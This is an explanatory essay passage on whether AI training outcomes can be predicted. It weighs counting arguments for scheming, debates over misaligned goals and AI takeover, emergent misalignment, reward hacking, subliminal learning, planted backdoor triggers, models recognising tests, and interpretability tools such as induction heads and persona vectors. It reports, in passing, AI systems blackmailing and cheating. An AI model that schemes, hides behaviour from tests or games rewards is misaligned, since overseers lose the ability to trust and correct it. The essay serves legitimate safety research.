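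Physicists also give equal weight to different microstates, but they have good reasons for doing so. By Liouville's theorem, molecular motion preserves the volume they use to compare groups of microstates. Training doesn't preserve volume in weight space, since gradient descent can take a large region of starting weights to a much smaller set of end points. Physicists can also specify every possible microstate and test their forecasts on real ice. Nobody has a comparable list of an AI's possible goals, or a record of successful forecasts based on counting them.

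The ice forecast barely depends on the exact weights because the count is so lopsided. The same reasoning is unsafe for AI goals, even if bad goals far outnumber good ones, because inductive bias can be as lopsided as the count. In the addition example, functions that fail on new problems vastly outnumber functions that succeed, yet training still finds one that succeeds.

Belrose and Pope make a related point about dice. Equal probabilities work for the six faces because manufacturers design dice to land on each one equally often, but not for all the angles at which a die could come to rest, because dice almost never balance on a corner.

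The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests saving the principle of indifference by applying it only to the variables that explain the others. If an AI's goals explain its behaviour, we could give equal weight to goals but not to behaviours. The addition example counts behaviours, so it would no longer refute the argument about scheming. Belrose and Pope reply that a network learns many context-dependent habits, and that its "goal" is only a label people use to summarise the result. Belrose later explained that this reply is a fallback, since the counting argument already fails if the principle is invalid.

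The fallback claim, that an AI's goals are only a summary of its behaviour, is the weaker part of their case. Even if it is true, an AI that consistently behaves as though it wants power could be just as dangerous as one that has the goal stored inside it.

### High and low path dependence

Counting final solutions also makes less sense if the result depends heavily on the path training takes. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger distinguishes between high path dependence, where separate training runs can produce very different models, and low path dependence, where they produce much the same model. Carlsmith draws a related distinction between arguments about the path SGD takes and arguments about the final model's properties.

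If path dependence is low, we can compare the possible final models and ask which of them training is more likely to produce. Some people expect schemers because a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, so training could arrive at a simple one. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the program needed to specify what the network does. Belrose and Pope object that "simple" is ambiguous. If it means having a short description in a language where likely things have short descriptions, then "simple" only means "likely", and we can't use our ordinary sense of simplicity to predict what training will find.

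If path dependence is high, the order of events matters. Carlsmith describes two routes to scheming:

- Training might accidentally give an AI an ambitious long-term goal. Once the AI understands its situation, it starts to scheme.
- The AI might come to understand its situation while it still has a goal that earns less than the highest reward. Training then pushes it towards one that earns more. Since so many goals lead to scheming, one of them may be close by.

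He finds these routes fairly worrying, but notes that gradient descent changes a network in small steps. A partial change towards scheming may not improve performance, so training might never complete it. A goal that doesn't lead to scheming could also be closer to where the network already is.

The seed experiments don't place networks clearly in either category. McCoy's 100 models had similar ordinary test scores, but they differed widely on some unfamiliar questions and all failed on others. A tendency to scheme could likewise vary between runs without affecting ordinary test scores.

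High path dependence would make forecasting harder, but it might give developers more control. Carlsmith suggests that they could train an AI against bad behaviour before it understands its situation, when it can't yet pretend to behave well. If path dependence were low and training usually produced a schemer, changing the random seed wouldn't help, and developers would have to change the data, the objective or the training method.

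### Do developers get what they train for?

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that an advanced AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own" (quoted in Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*). This claim is broader than the counting argument for scheming, because an AI could have misaligned preferences without scheming during training. Yudkowsky and Soares draw an analogy with evolution in their book. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out calorie-rich food, but someone watching them would have struggled to predict that their descendants would love ice cream, which didn't exist at the time.

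However, being unable to predict an AI's preferences exactly doesn't imply that they will almost certainly be wrong. In the two-weight model with random starting weights, nobody can predict exactly what the trained model will output on (1, 0), but there is about a 99.5% chance that the output will be within 0.2 of 0.5. An AI's preferences could be unpredictable in the same way and still be close to what its developers intended. They would be almost certain to be wrong only if training connected them loosely to human values, or if even a small difference from those values were disastrous. Both are possible, but neither follows from our inability to predict the details.

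Barnett and colleagues, who founded a company that works on automating jobs, think that training data shape an AI's values predictably, much as a culture shapes the values of people who grow up in it. They argue that evolution is a poor model of gradient descent because evolution can act on a brain only through the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network directly, so it is more like human learning. Someone who grows up in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest, for example, will probably come to agree.

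Barnett and colleagues also point out that millions of people use AI systems every day, often in situations that weren't in the training data, and rarely if ever find them plotting against humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares cite blackmail, cheating and antisemitism by AI systems as evidence of alien motives, but Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all recognisably human behaviours.

The results on emergent misalignment support only part of this view. The models trained on insecure code behaved like villains from human writing, which fits the idea that AI systems pick up human motives. But researchers who knew the training data didn't predict the result. The example of lending at interest may also make the theory look stronger than it is, because we already know a great deal about how people raised in a given culture turn out and have no such experience with AI systems more capable than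 us.

Barnett and colleagues mainly object that nobody can test Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. If it makes predictions only about superintelligence, no observation of current systems can count against it, which is a serious problem for anyone who holds it with great confidence. But if the optimistic theory predicts only that today's assistants will usually behave well, their good behaviour can't show which theory is right. To make progress, both sides need to predict something the other doesn't expect.

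Ajeya Cotra's essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Cold Takes, 2022) describes one such test. Suppose researchers show that a model can recognise red, and then reward it for approaching red objects. If they correctly predicted that it would approach purple objects instead, that would be evidence that they understood how trained behaviour differs from what was rewarded. Cotra expects training like today's to lead eventually to an AI takeover, but she writes that many successes of this kind, in different areas, would probably change her views a lot.

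In 2022 she doubted that we could learn much from experiments on existing models, partly because those models didn't understand their own situation well enough to manipulate their training. That objection is weaker now that models such as GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes show signs of recognising when they are being tested.

### What ignorance can support

If we don't know which goals training produces, we should be uncertain about the goals of future AI. *Counting arguments in AI safety* draws this conclusion but rejects the further inference that doom is highly probable. Someone who gives misaligned goals a probability of 99% needs evidence about which goals training tends to produce, because a long list of possible goals isn't enough.

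The same standard applies to optimists. Belrose and Pope conclude that without the principle of indifference there is very little reason to worry about scheming. That goes too far, because refuting an argument for a high probability of scheming doesn't show that the probability is low, and their evidence about the biases of training is suggestive at best. Barnett and colleagues have better grounds for optimism about systems similar to today's, which developers can test and correct. The record with those systems is much less informative about systems that can recognise tests or do serious damage before anyone corrects them.

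Caution can be justified even when the range of plausible probabilities is wide. Quirk is less convinced than Yudkowsky and Soares that a superintelligence would turn against people, but he argues that we shouldn't build one whether the probability is 10%, 50% or 90%. But someone who expects advanced AI to save many lives might accept a 10% risk and reject a 90% one, so it matters a great deal to them whether better evidence could narrow the range.

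## How could interpretability and theory make the outcome more predictable?

Mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network works inside, or a mathematical theory of training could provide better evidence about where training leads. Either might help us with three very different tasks: describing the mechanism that a finished network uses, detecting a change while training is still running, and predicting the result beforehand from the data and settings. Once chemists had crystals of ritonavir's Form II, they could work out its structure and check new capsules for it, but they learned this too late to warn anyone in 1996.

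The evidence is strongest for description, at least in small networks. Researchers have also detected many internal changes, but *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that they nearly always did so by examining saved checkpoints after a run had ended. The evidence is weakest for prediction, although there have been a few successes.

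### Adding on five circles at once

Nanda, Chan and colleagues give one of the most complete descriptions of a trained network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got all its training sums right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

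The finished network used essentially the Clock algorithm, which adds two numbers by adding their angles on a circle. But it used five circles at once. On each circle, consecutive numbers are k/113 of a turn apart, where k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. To choose an answer to a + b, the network gives each candidate c a score of roughly

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), added up over the five values of k

The right answer scores 5, because the cosine on each of the five circles is 1. One circle alone would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. On the circle with k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because eight steps make almost one full turn. Over all five circles, the same wrong answer scores only about 1.4.

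Nanda and colleagues tested this description by interfering with the network. Removing the five frequencies from its output reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. They also replaced 433 of the network's 512 hidden units with short trigonometric formulas, which raised the loss by only 3%. These tests could easily have failed if the description were wrong, so they are much better evidence than a plausible story. But the analysis took a lot of manual work on a network with one layer and one task, and nobody has described a large language model this completely.

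### Progress that the test score doesn't show

Nanda and colleagues then used the algorithm to study how the network had learned it. They calculated two new losses throughout training. For the restricted loss, they kept only the five key frequencies in the network's output, so this loss falls as the algorithm takes shape. For the excluded loss, they removed those five frequencies and measured the loss on the training sums. This loss stays low while the network relies on memorised answers.

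| Phase | Passes through the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on new sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | starts to fall | rises | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | falls suddenly |

The network therefore built its algorithm during 8,000 passes in which the training and test losses changed little. Test performance then improved suddenly as weight decay removed the memorised answers that were still interfering. Someone watching only the test score would have seen little change for most of the run.

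But both measures depend on the five key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues found by analysing the finished network. Two of their other measures don't require knowing those frequencies. The first, how few frequencies the weights use, changed sharply only during cleanup. The second, the total size of the weights, began to fall earlier, but a fall in size doesn't show what a network is learning. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

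### Induction heads

The best-studied internal change in language models is the formation of induction heads. An attention head is a part of a transformer that picks out earlier fragments of the text and copies information from them. An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared, so after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely.

This takes two heads in different layers. A "previous-token head" attaches to each fragment a record of the fragment before it, so "sat" carries the record "cat". The induction head then finds a record that matches the current fragment, "cat", and copies the fragment carrying that record, "sat".

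Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text, by comparing the loss on the 500th fragment of a passage with the loss on the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, this ability improved sharply during a short window early in training, as induction heads formed. According to Barez and colleagues, the window ran from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion fragments of training text. The overall loss curve had only a small bump during this window.

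Induction heads and in-context learning could appear at the same time without one causing the other, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They built the record of the previous fragment directly into the attention calculation, so that a single layer could form an induction head. One-layer models then acquired an ability they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it sooner. Disabling the induction heads in small trained models also greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence that these heads account for most in-context learning is only correlational.

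In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) held chosen internal signals fixed throughout training on artificial data. They identified three smaller circuits that interact to form an induction head, which helped to explain how the data affects when the head forms. Barez and colleagues add that in such controlled settings many heads develop gradually and their contributions add up. A network's ability can therefore jump sharply without a sharp change in any one part.

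Induction heads appear so regularly that we can confidently expect them in the next language model of a similar design, but this expectation is extrapolated from earlier runs. Researchers originally found these heads by examining the insides of trained networks, and no theory had predicted them.

### Tracking the learning coefficient

Nanda's measures work only for one algorithm on one task. Researchers in developmental interpretability look for more general signs that a network is changing, mainly by estimating the learning coefficient λ at many checkpoints. A low λ means many small changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged.

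To estimate λ, researchers start from a checkpoint and let the weights wander nearby under Langevin dynamics, with a pull that keeps them from straying far. They record the average loss on the way:

estimated λ = (average loss nearby − loss at the checkpoint) / temperature

If the loss is a parabola in one weight, the average extra loss is half the temperature, so λ is 1/2. If the loss rises like w⁴, the average extra loss is a quarter of the temperature, so λ is 1/4. We found the same values earlier by measuring widths.

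In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied this to a language model with about 3 million weights and to a transformer that performed linear regression and had about 50,000 weights. They divided training into stages at the points where λ briefly stopped changing.

The language model went through five stages. It first learned which fragments tend to follow each other, then common longer phrases. In the next two stages it formed previous-token heads and induction heads. The regression model first learned to give the best answer it could without using the examples in its input. It then learned to use them, and finally specialised in the kind of data it was trained on. Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages with different seeds. In the regression model, ordinary measures of curvature didn't show clear boundaries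 between stages.

This is useful evidence that λ responds to real changes in a network, because λ can be calculated without knowing the mechanism. But Hoogland and colleagues marked out the stages first and then searched for changes in structure or behaviour to match them. So much changes during training that some matches are likely, and a few stages had no clear match. We also can't recognise a pause in λ until we see what follows it. Barez and colleagues report that no one has yet used λ to predict a transition before it happened.

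Some internal changes come early enough to serve as a warning. Barez and colleagues describe work by Angelica Chen and colleagues (2024), in which attention patterns that follow grammar formed before a model's scores on a grammar test improved. When the researchers suppressed those patterns, the improvement came later. Zucchet and colleagues (2025) found that circuits for recalling facts formed while a model's factual knowledge appeared to have stalled. To use such changes to predict outcomes, researchers would have to choose a signal using one run and then apply it to a new run whose outcome they didn't know.

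### Measuring a trait before training it in

Persona vectors come closer to a forecast. Anthropic researchers introduced them in 2025 to measure character traits such as malice, sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) and a tendency to make things up. The measurements use a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent a text inside the network.

The method needs only a description of the trait in words. An automatic procedure uses the description to collect answers that show the trait and answers that don't. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the persona vector is the difference between the averages:

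v = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations without it)

Suppose the activations had only two entries, with averages of (3, 5) and (0, 1). Then v is (3, 4), which has length 5. We can measure how far any text's activations point in that direction by multiplying them by v, entry by entry, adding the results and dividing by 5. A training example with activations (2, 1) scores 2, while one with activations (4, −3) scores 0.

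Barez and colleagues report that scoring the training data in this way before fine-tuning identifies both whole datasets and single examples that would instil the trait. They also found that personality changes during fine-tuning, whether intended or not, correlate strongly with movement along the vector. This correlation concerns a model that is already changing, so it is more useful for detecting changes than for predicting them. Steering the model along the vector during fine-tuning can limit how much of the trait it acquires.

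Scoring data before training on it provides the kind of forecast that was missing in the insecure code case. The scores probably work because the network already learned to represent the trait during pretraining, so fine-tuning only has to move the network along that representation. This fits the finding by Soligo and colleagues that general misalignment was the easier solution for a pretrained model to reach. Barez and colleagues cite two similar results from 2026. In one, persona features in the activations predicted whether a fine-tuned model would show emergent misalignment. In the other, signals available before fine-tuning predicted the resulting model's alignment.

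These methods have limits. We can compute a vector only for a trait that someone has thought of. The vector also comes from a network that has already learned to represent the trait, so we can't use it to forecast what pretraining will produce from random weights. Even if the scores had a correlation of 0.9 with the final trait, the typical error of a forecast would be about 44% of the spread between datasets.

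Abahana and colleagues (2026), whom Barez and colleagues cite, tried to predict reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn high reward while its answers get worse for users. They used signals from the training process, including how uncertain the reward model was and how varied the outputs were. Given one case where reward hacking followed and one where it didn't, their method would rank the first as riskier 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is accurate enough to decide which runs to examine more closely, but not to declare a run safe.

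### Tracing behaviour back to the data

Data attribution tries to identify which training examples produced a model's behaviour. The simplest method searches for matching text. OLMoTrace (2025) can search trillions of fragments of training text for passages that appear word for word in a model's output. This finds text that the model may have memorised, but it can't explain an answer that combines many sources.

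Influence functions instead estimate how the trained weights would change if one example counted for slightly more or less:

change in weights ≈ −(change in the example's weight) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on that example)

H is the table of curvatures of the training loss. For example, a model might have a single weight w that has to match ten numbers as closely as possible, with a loss of half the average squared difference. If the numbers average 5, training ends at w = 5, and H is 1. If one of the numbers is 14, the gradient of its loss at w = 5 is 5 − 14 = −9. Removing that number takes away its 1/10 share of the average, so the formula predicts that w will change by −0.9, to 4.1. Retraining without it would give exactly 4.

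The formula fails when many solutions fit the data equally well. In our model with two weights, the loss is flat along the line of solutions, so H has no inverse. Newer versions solve this by adding a penalty for moving away from the trained weights and their predictions. But the estimate then describes a small shift of the solution that training actually found. We can learn little from it about whether different data would have led training to a different solution, which is the harder part to forecast.

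Developers can also change the training data and see what happens. In Deep Ignorance (2026), O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological hazards from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models didn't acquire the targeted knowledge, and it was difficult to restore through adversarial fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual fragments of text instead of whole documents. This did less damage to other abilities and worked better on larger models, over a hundredfold range of scale.

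It seems fairly safe to predict that a model won't know specialised facts that its training data leave out. Dispositions are harder to control by leaving material out. The insecure code contained nothing about AI enslaving humans, so a filter for statements about AI would have let all of it through.

Changing the data can also have side effects. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which adding one person's details made a model memorise other people's details about 7.5 times as much. In another experiment, a "student" model picked up a hidden bias from a "teacher" model by training on number sequences the teacher had produced, an effect its discoverers call subliminal learning. Nobody reading those numbers would have noticed the bias, so inspecting the data by eye can't be a complete safeguard.

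### Theories that predicted something new

Grokking is one of the clearest cases where a theory predicted which solution training would reach. Varma and colleagues (2023) explained it as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. Suppose memorising takes one unit of weight for each training example, while the general method takes 1,000 units however many examples there are. Weight decay favours whichever uses less weight, so training should settle on the general method when there are more than about 1,000 examples.

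If this is right, a network that has learned the general method should lose it if training continues on too few examples, and a network trained on an amount of data near the threshold may generalise late and only partly. Varma and colleagues predicted both effects, which they called ungrokking and semi-grokking, and then observed them.

This is more impressive than explaining grokking, because few people would have guessed that more training could make a network lose its ability to generalise. But the researchers knew both competing solutions in advance. Barez and colleagues also caution that no one has shown that numerical results from these experiments apply to the pretraining of large language models.

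Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, predict how the time an induction head takes to form depends on input length. They studied a simplified task and a modified transformer, and proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of weight space. In experiments, only three of these mattered for the head's formation. By analysing those three, they found that the time until the head forms grows with the square of the input length. A forecaster would still have to measure the time at one length to estimate it at others. If the head took 1,000 steps to form with inputs of 100 fragments, it should take about 4,000 with inputs of 200.

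Barez and colleagues describe a method by Snell and colleagues (2024) for forecasting when an ability will appear in real language models. Fine-tuning on a task brings out the ability in smaller models than usual. The researchers measured how this effect depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, and used the result to estimate when the ability would appear without fine-tuning. The method worked for models trained with up to four times as much computation as the ones used to make the forecast. By comparison, OpenAI and Meta made good forecasts of loss and some test scores across a roughly ten-thousand-fold difference in computation.

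Some forecasts can be made only after training has finished. Jones and colleagues (2025) studied a model's riskiest responses to a small sample of requests and used them to estimate how often it would behave harmfully across up to a thousand times as many. Such an estimate would help a company decide whether to release a model, but not predict what the next training run will produce.

### The case for learning mechanics

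Simon and colleagues hope that results like these will eventually form part of learning mechanics, a theory that, much like mechanics in physics, would predict measurable quantities, starting from the rules of training. They also want to be explicit about where the theory stops working. They expect it to fail for many small or specially constructed networks, but accept this if it works for the networks people use.

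One proposal treats learning mechanics as the physics of neural networks, mechanistic interpretability as the biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals as the psychology. Interpretability researchers would give theorists well-defined phenomena to explain, such as induction heads. Theorists would explain how such mechanisms form, and would test the assumptions that interpretability researchers rely on. One such assumption is that each concept corresponds to a direction in the activations, as it does in a persona vector.

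Simon and colleagues compare the role of their theory to that of evolution in biology. The comparison also suggests a limit, because evolution explains much about why animals are the way they are, but biologists can rarely use it to predict which new species will appear.

They reply to several doubts, including that researchers have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades without finding one. They answer that large networks are recent, that experiments on them are quick and cheap, and that other sciences also took decades to mature. These are fair reasons to keep trying, but they don't show when the theory will be ready. They expect their list of open problems to be solvable within about ten years, while developers are releasing new models every few months.

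Another objection is that language models are far too complicated to understand from first principles. Simon and colleagues reply that a theory of one part can be useful without a theory of the whole, and give the rules for setting learning rates in larger networks as an example. That is true for engineering, but it is less reassuring if we want to predict how a model will behave, because its behaviour may depend on how all the parts work together.

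They also consider the view that AI will develop the theory before people do. They think human experts will stay involved for some time, and that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand. Even if an AI produced the theory, people could check it in the usual way, by testing its predictions.

### Can laws about aggregates reveal goals?

One objection to such laws is that they are too low-level. Someone could know a network's loss, temperature and sharpness exactly and still not know what goals it will pursue. Simon and colleagues answer that we need to study networks at every level, and that interpretability can connect the low-level laws to a network's goals and behavior. They also accept that learning mechanics can't answer questions about meaning on its own. For example, nobody can write down a formula that tells cats from dogs using the brightness of pixels,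 which is why engineers train networks to do it.

Betley and colleagues found that training a model on insecure code made it broadly misaligned, but the same code did not have this effect when the user in the training examples requested it for a computer security class. The two datasets are almost the same size and have very similar statistics. Laws about width, learning rate and sharpness would predict the same outcome for both, because they don't account for the intention that the text implies, which is where the datasets differ. Knowing the laws that govern a system's parts also doesn't guarantee that we can predict its behavior. Physicists had known the laws that govern atoms for about 70 years when Form II, a new crystal form of the drug ritonavir, appeared unexpectedly.

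But low-level quantities can help predict a model's goals once someone has identified the possible outcomes. Soligo and colleagues compared general and narrow misalignment by their loss and by how well they withstood random changes to the weights. The solution that training normally finds did better on both measures, though neither is defined in terms of meaning. So the objection is right that we can't learn what the candidate goals are from aggregates, but aggregates may help us judge which candidate training will produce.

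To make the outcome more predictable, researchers would first have to solve three of the open problems that Simon and colleagues list. One is to develop a theory of data that identifies which features of a dataset determine what a network learns. Word frequencies follow simple laws, but we can't use them to tell a saboteur from a teacher.

We also need to know whether training favours the simplest function that fits the data, and what "simplest" means. In the model with two weights, different definitions lead to different predictions. If simple means having small weights, the simplest solution is (0.5, 0.5), which outputs 0.5 on the input (1, 0). If it means using as few weights as possible, the simplest solutions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which output 1 and 0 on the same input. For this model, we can work out that gradient descent from (0, 0) reaches (0.5, 0.5). For large networks, nobody knows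 which measure of simplicity predicts the result of training, or whether any single measure does.

Researchers have no agreed definition of a feature, the basic unit that interpretability tries to find. Their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Barez and colleagues list several problems with sparse autoencoders, including duplicate features and features that change with the random seed used in training the autoencoder. If two researchers can't agree on whether a network contains a "deception feature", they can't check a forecast that it would develop one.

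### What a convincing prediction would look like

A convincing forecast would concern behaviour that the training loss leaves open, and the forecasters would publish it before the run. Suppose a team assembles 40 fine-tuning datasets. Some are harmful in subtle ways, some are harmless, and some only look harmful, like the insecure code for a security class. The forecasters may examine the pretrained network and the data. For each dataset, they state the probability that the fine-tuned model will give misaligned answers to more than 5% of a fixed list of unrelated questions. The team then trains a model on each dataset and scores each forecast:

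penalty = (stated probability − result)²

The result is 1 if the model passes the 5% mark and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% gets an average penalty of 0.25, while someone who says 80% and is right 80% of the time gets 0.16. Training several models on each dataset with different seeds would show how much of the remaining error is due to chance.

The forecasters should also have to beat simpler methods. One group of experts could make forecasts from the datasets alone, and another could fine-tune a much smaller model and assume the large one will turn out the same way. If persona vectors or another internal measurement did clearly better than both, on a model its inventors had never worked with, that would be good evidence that looking inside a network helps to predict what training will do to it. The number sequences from the subliminal learning experiment would be a good addition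 to the test, because experts who only read the data would find no clue to the result.

Forecasting pretraining in this way would be much harder because there is no trained network to examine beforehand and each large run is expensive. Researchers could begin with small language models and many seeds and try to predict what share of runs will learn one rule rather than another, as in the experiments on grammar. Even predicting those shares from the training sentences alone would go beyond any current theory.

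Forecasts about behaviour that a model might hide during tests are also hard to score. Researchers can get around this by planting the behaviour themselves, as Betley and colleagues did with their trigger phrase. One team would train some models with a hidden trigger and some without, and a second team would use the data and saved checkpoints to identify which models have it. A poor score would be a strong reason not to rely on the second team's method, but a good score would not prove that the method works on a frontier model, because planted behaviour may be easier to find than behaviour that arises by itself.
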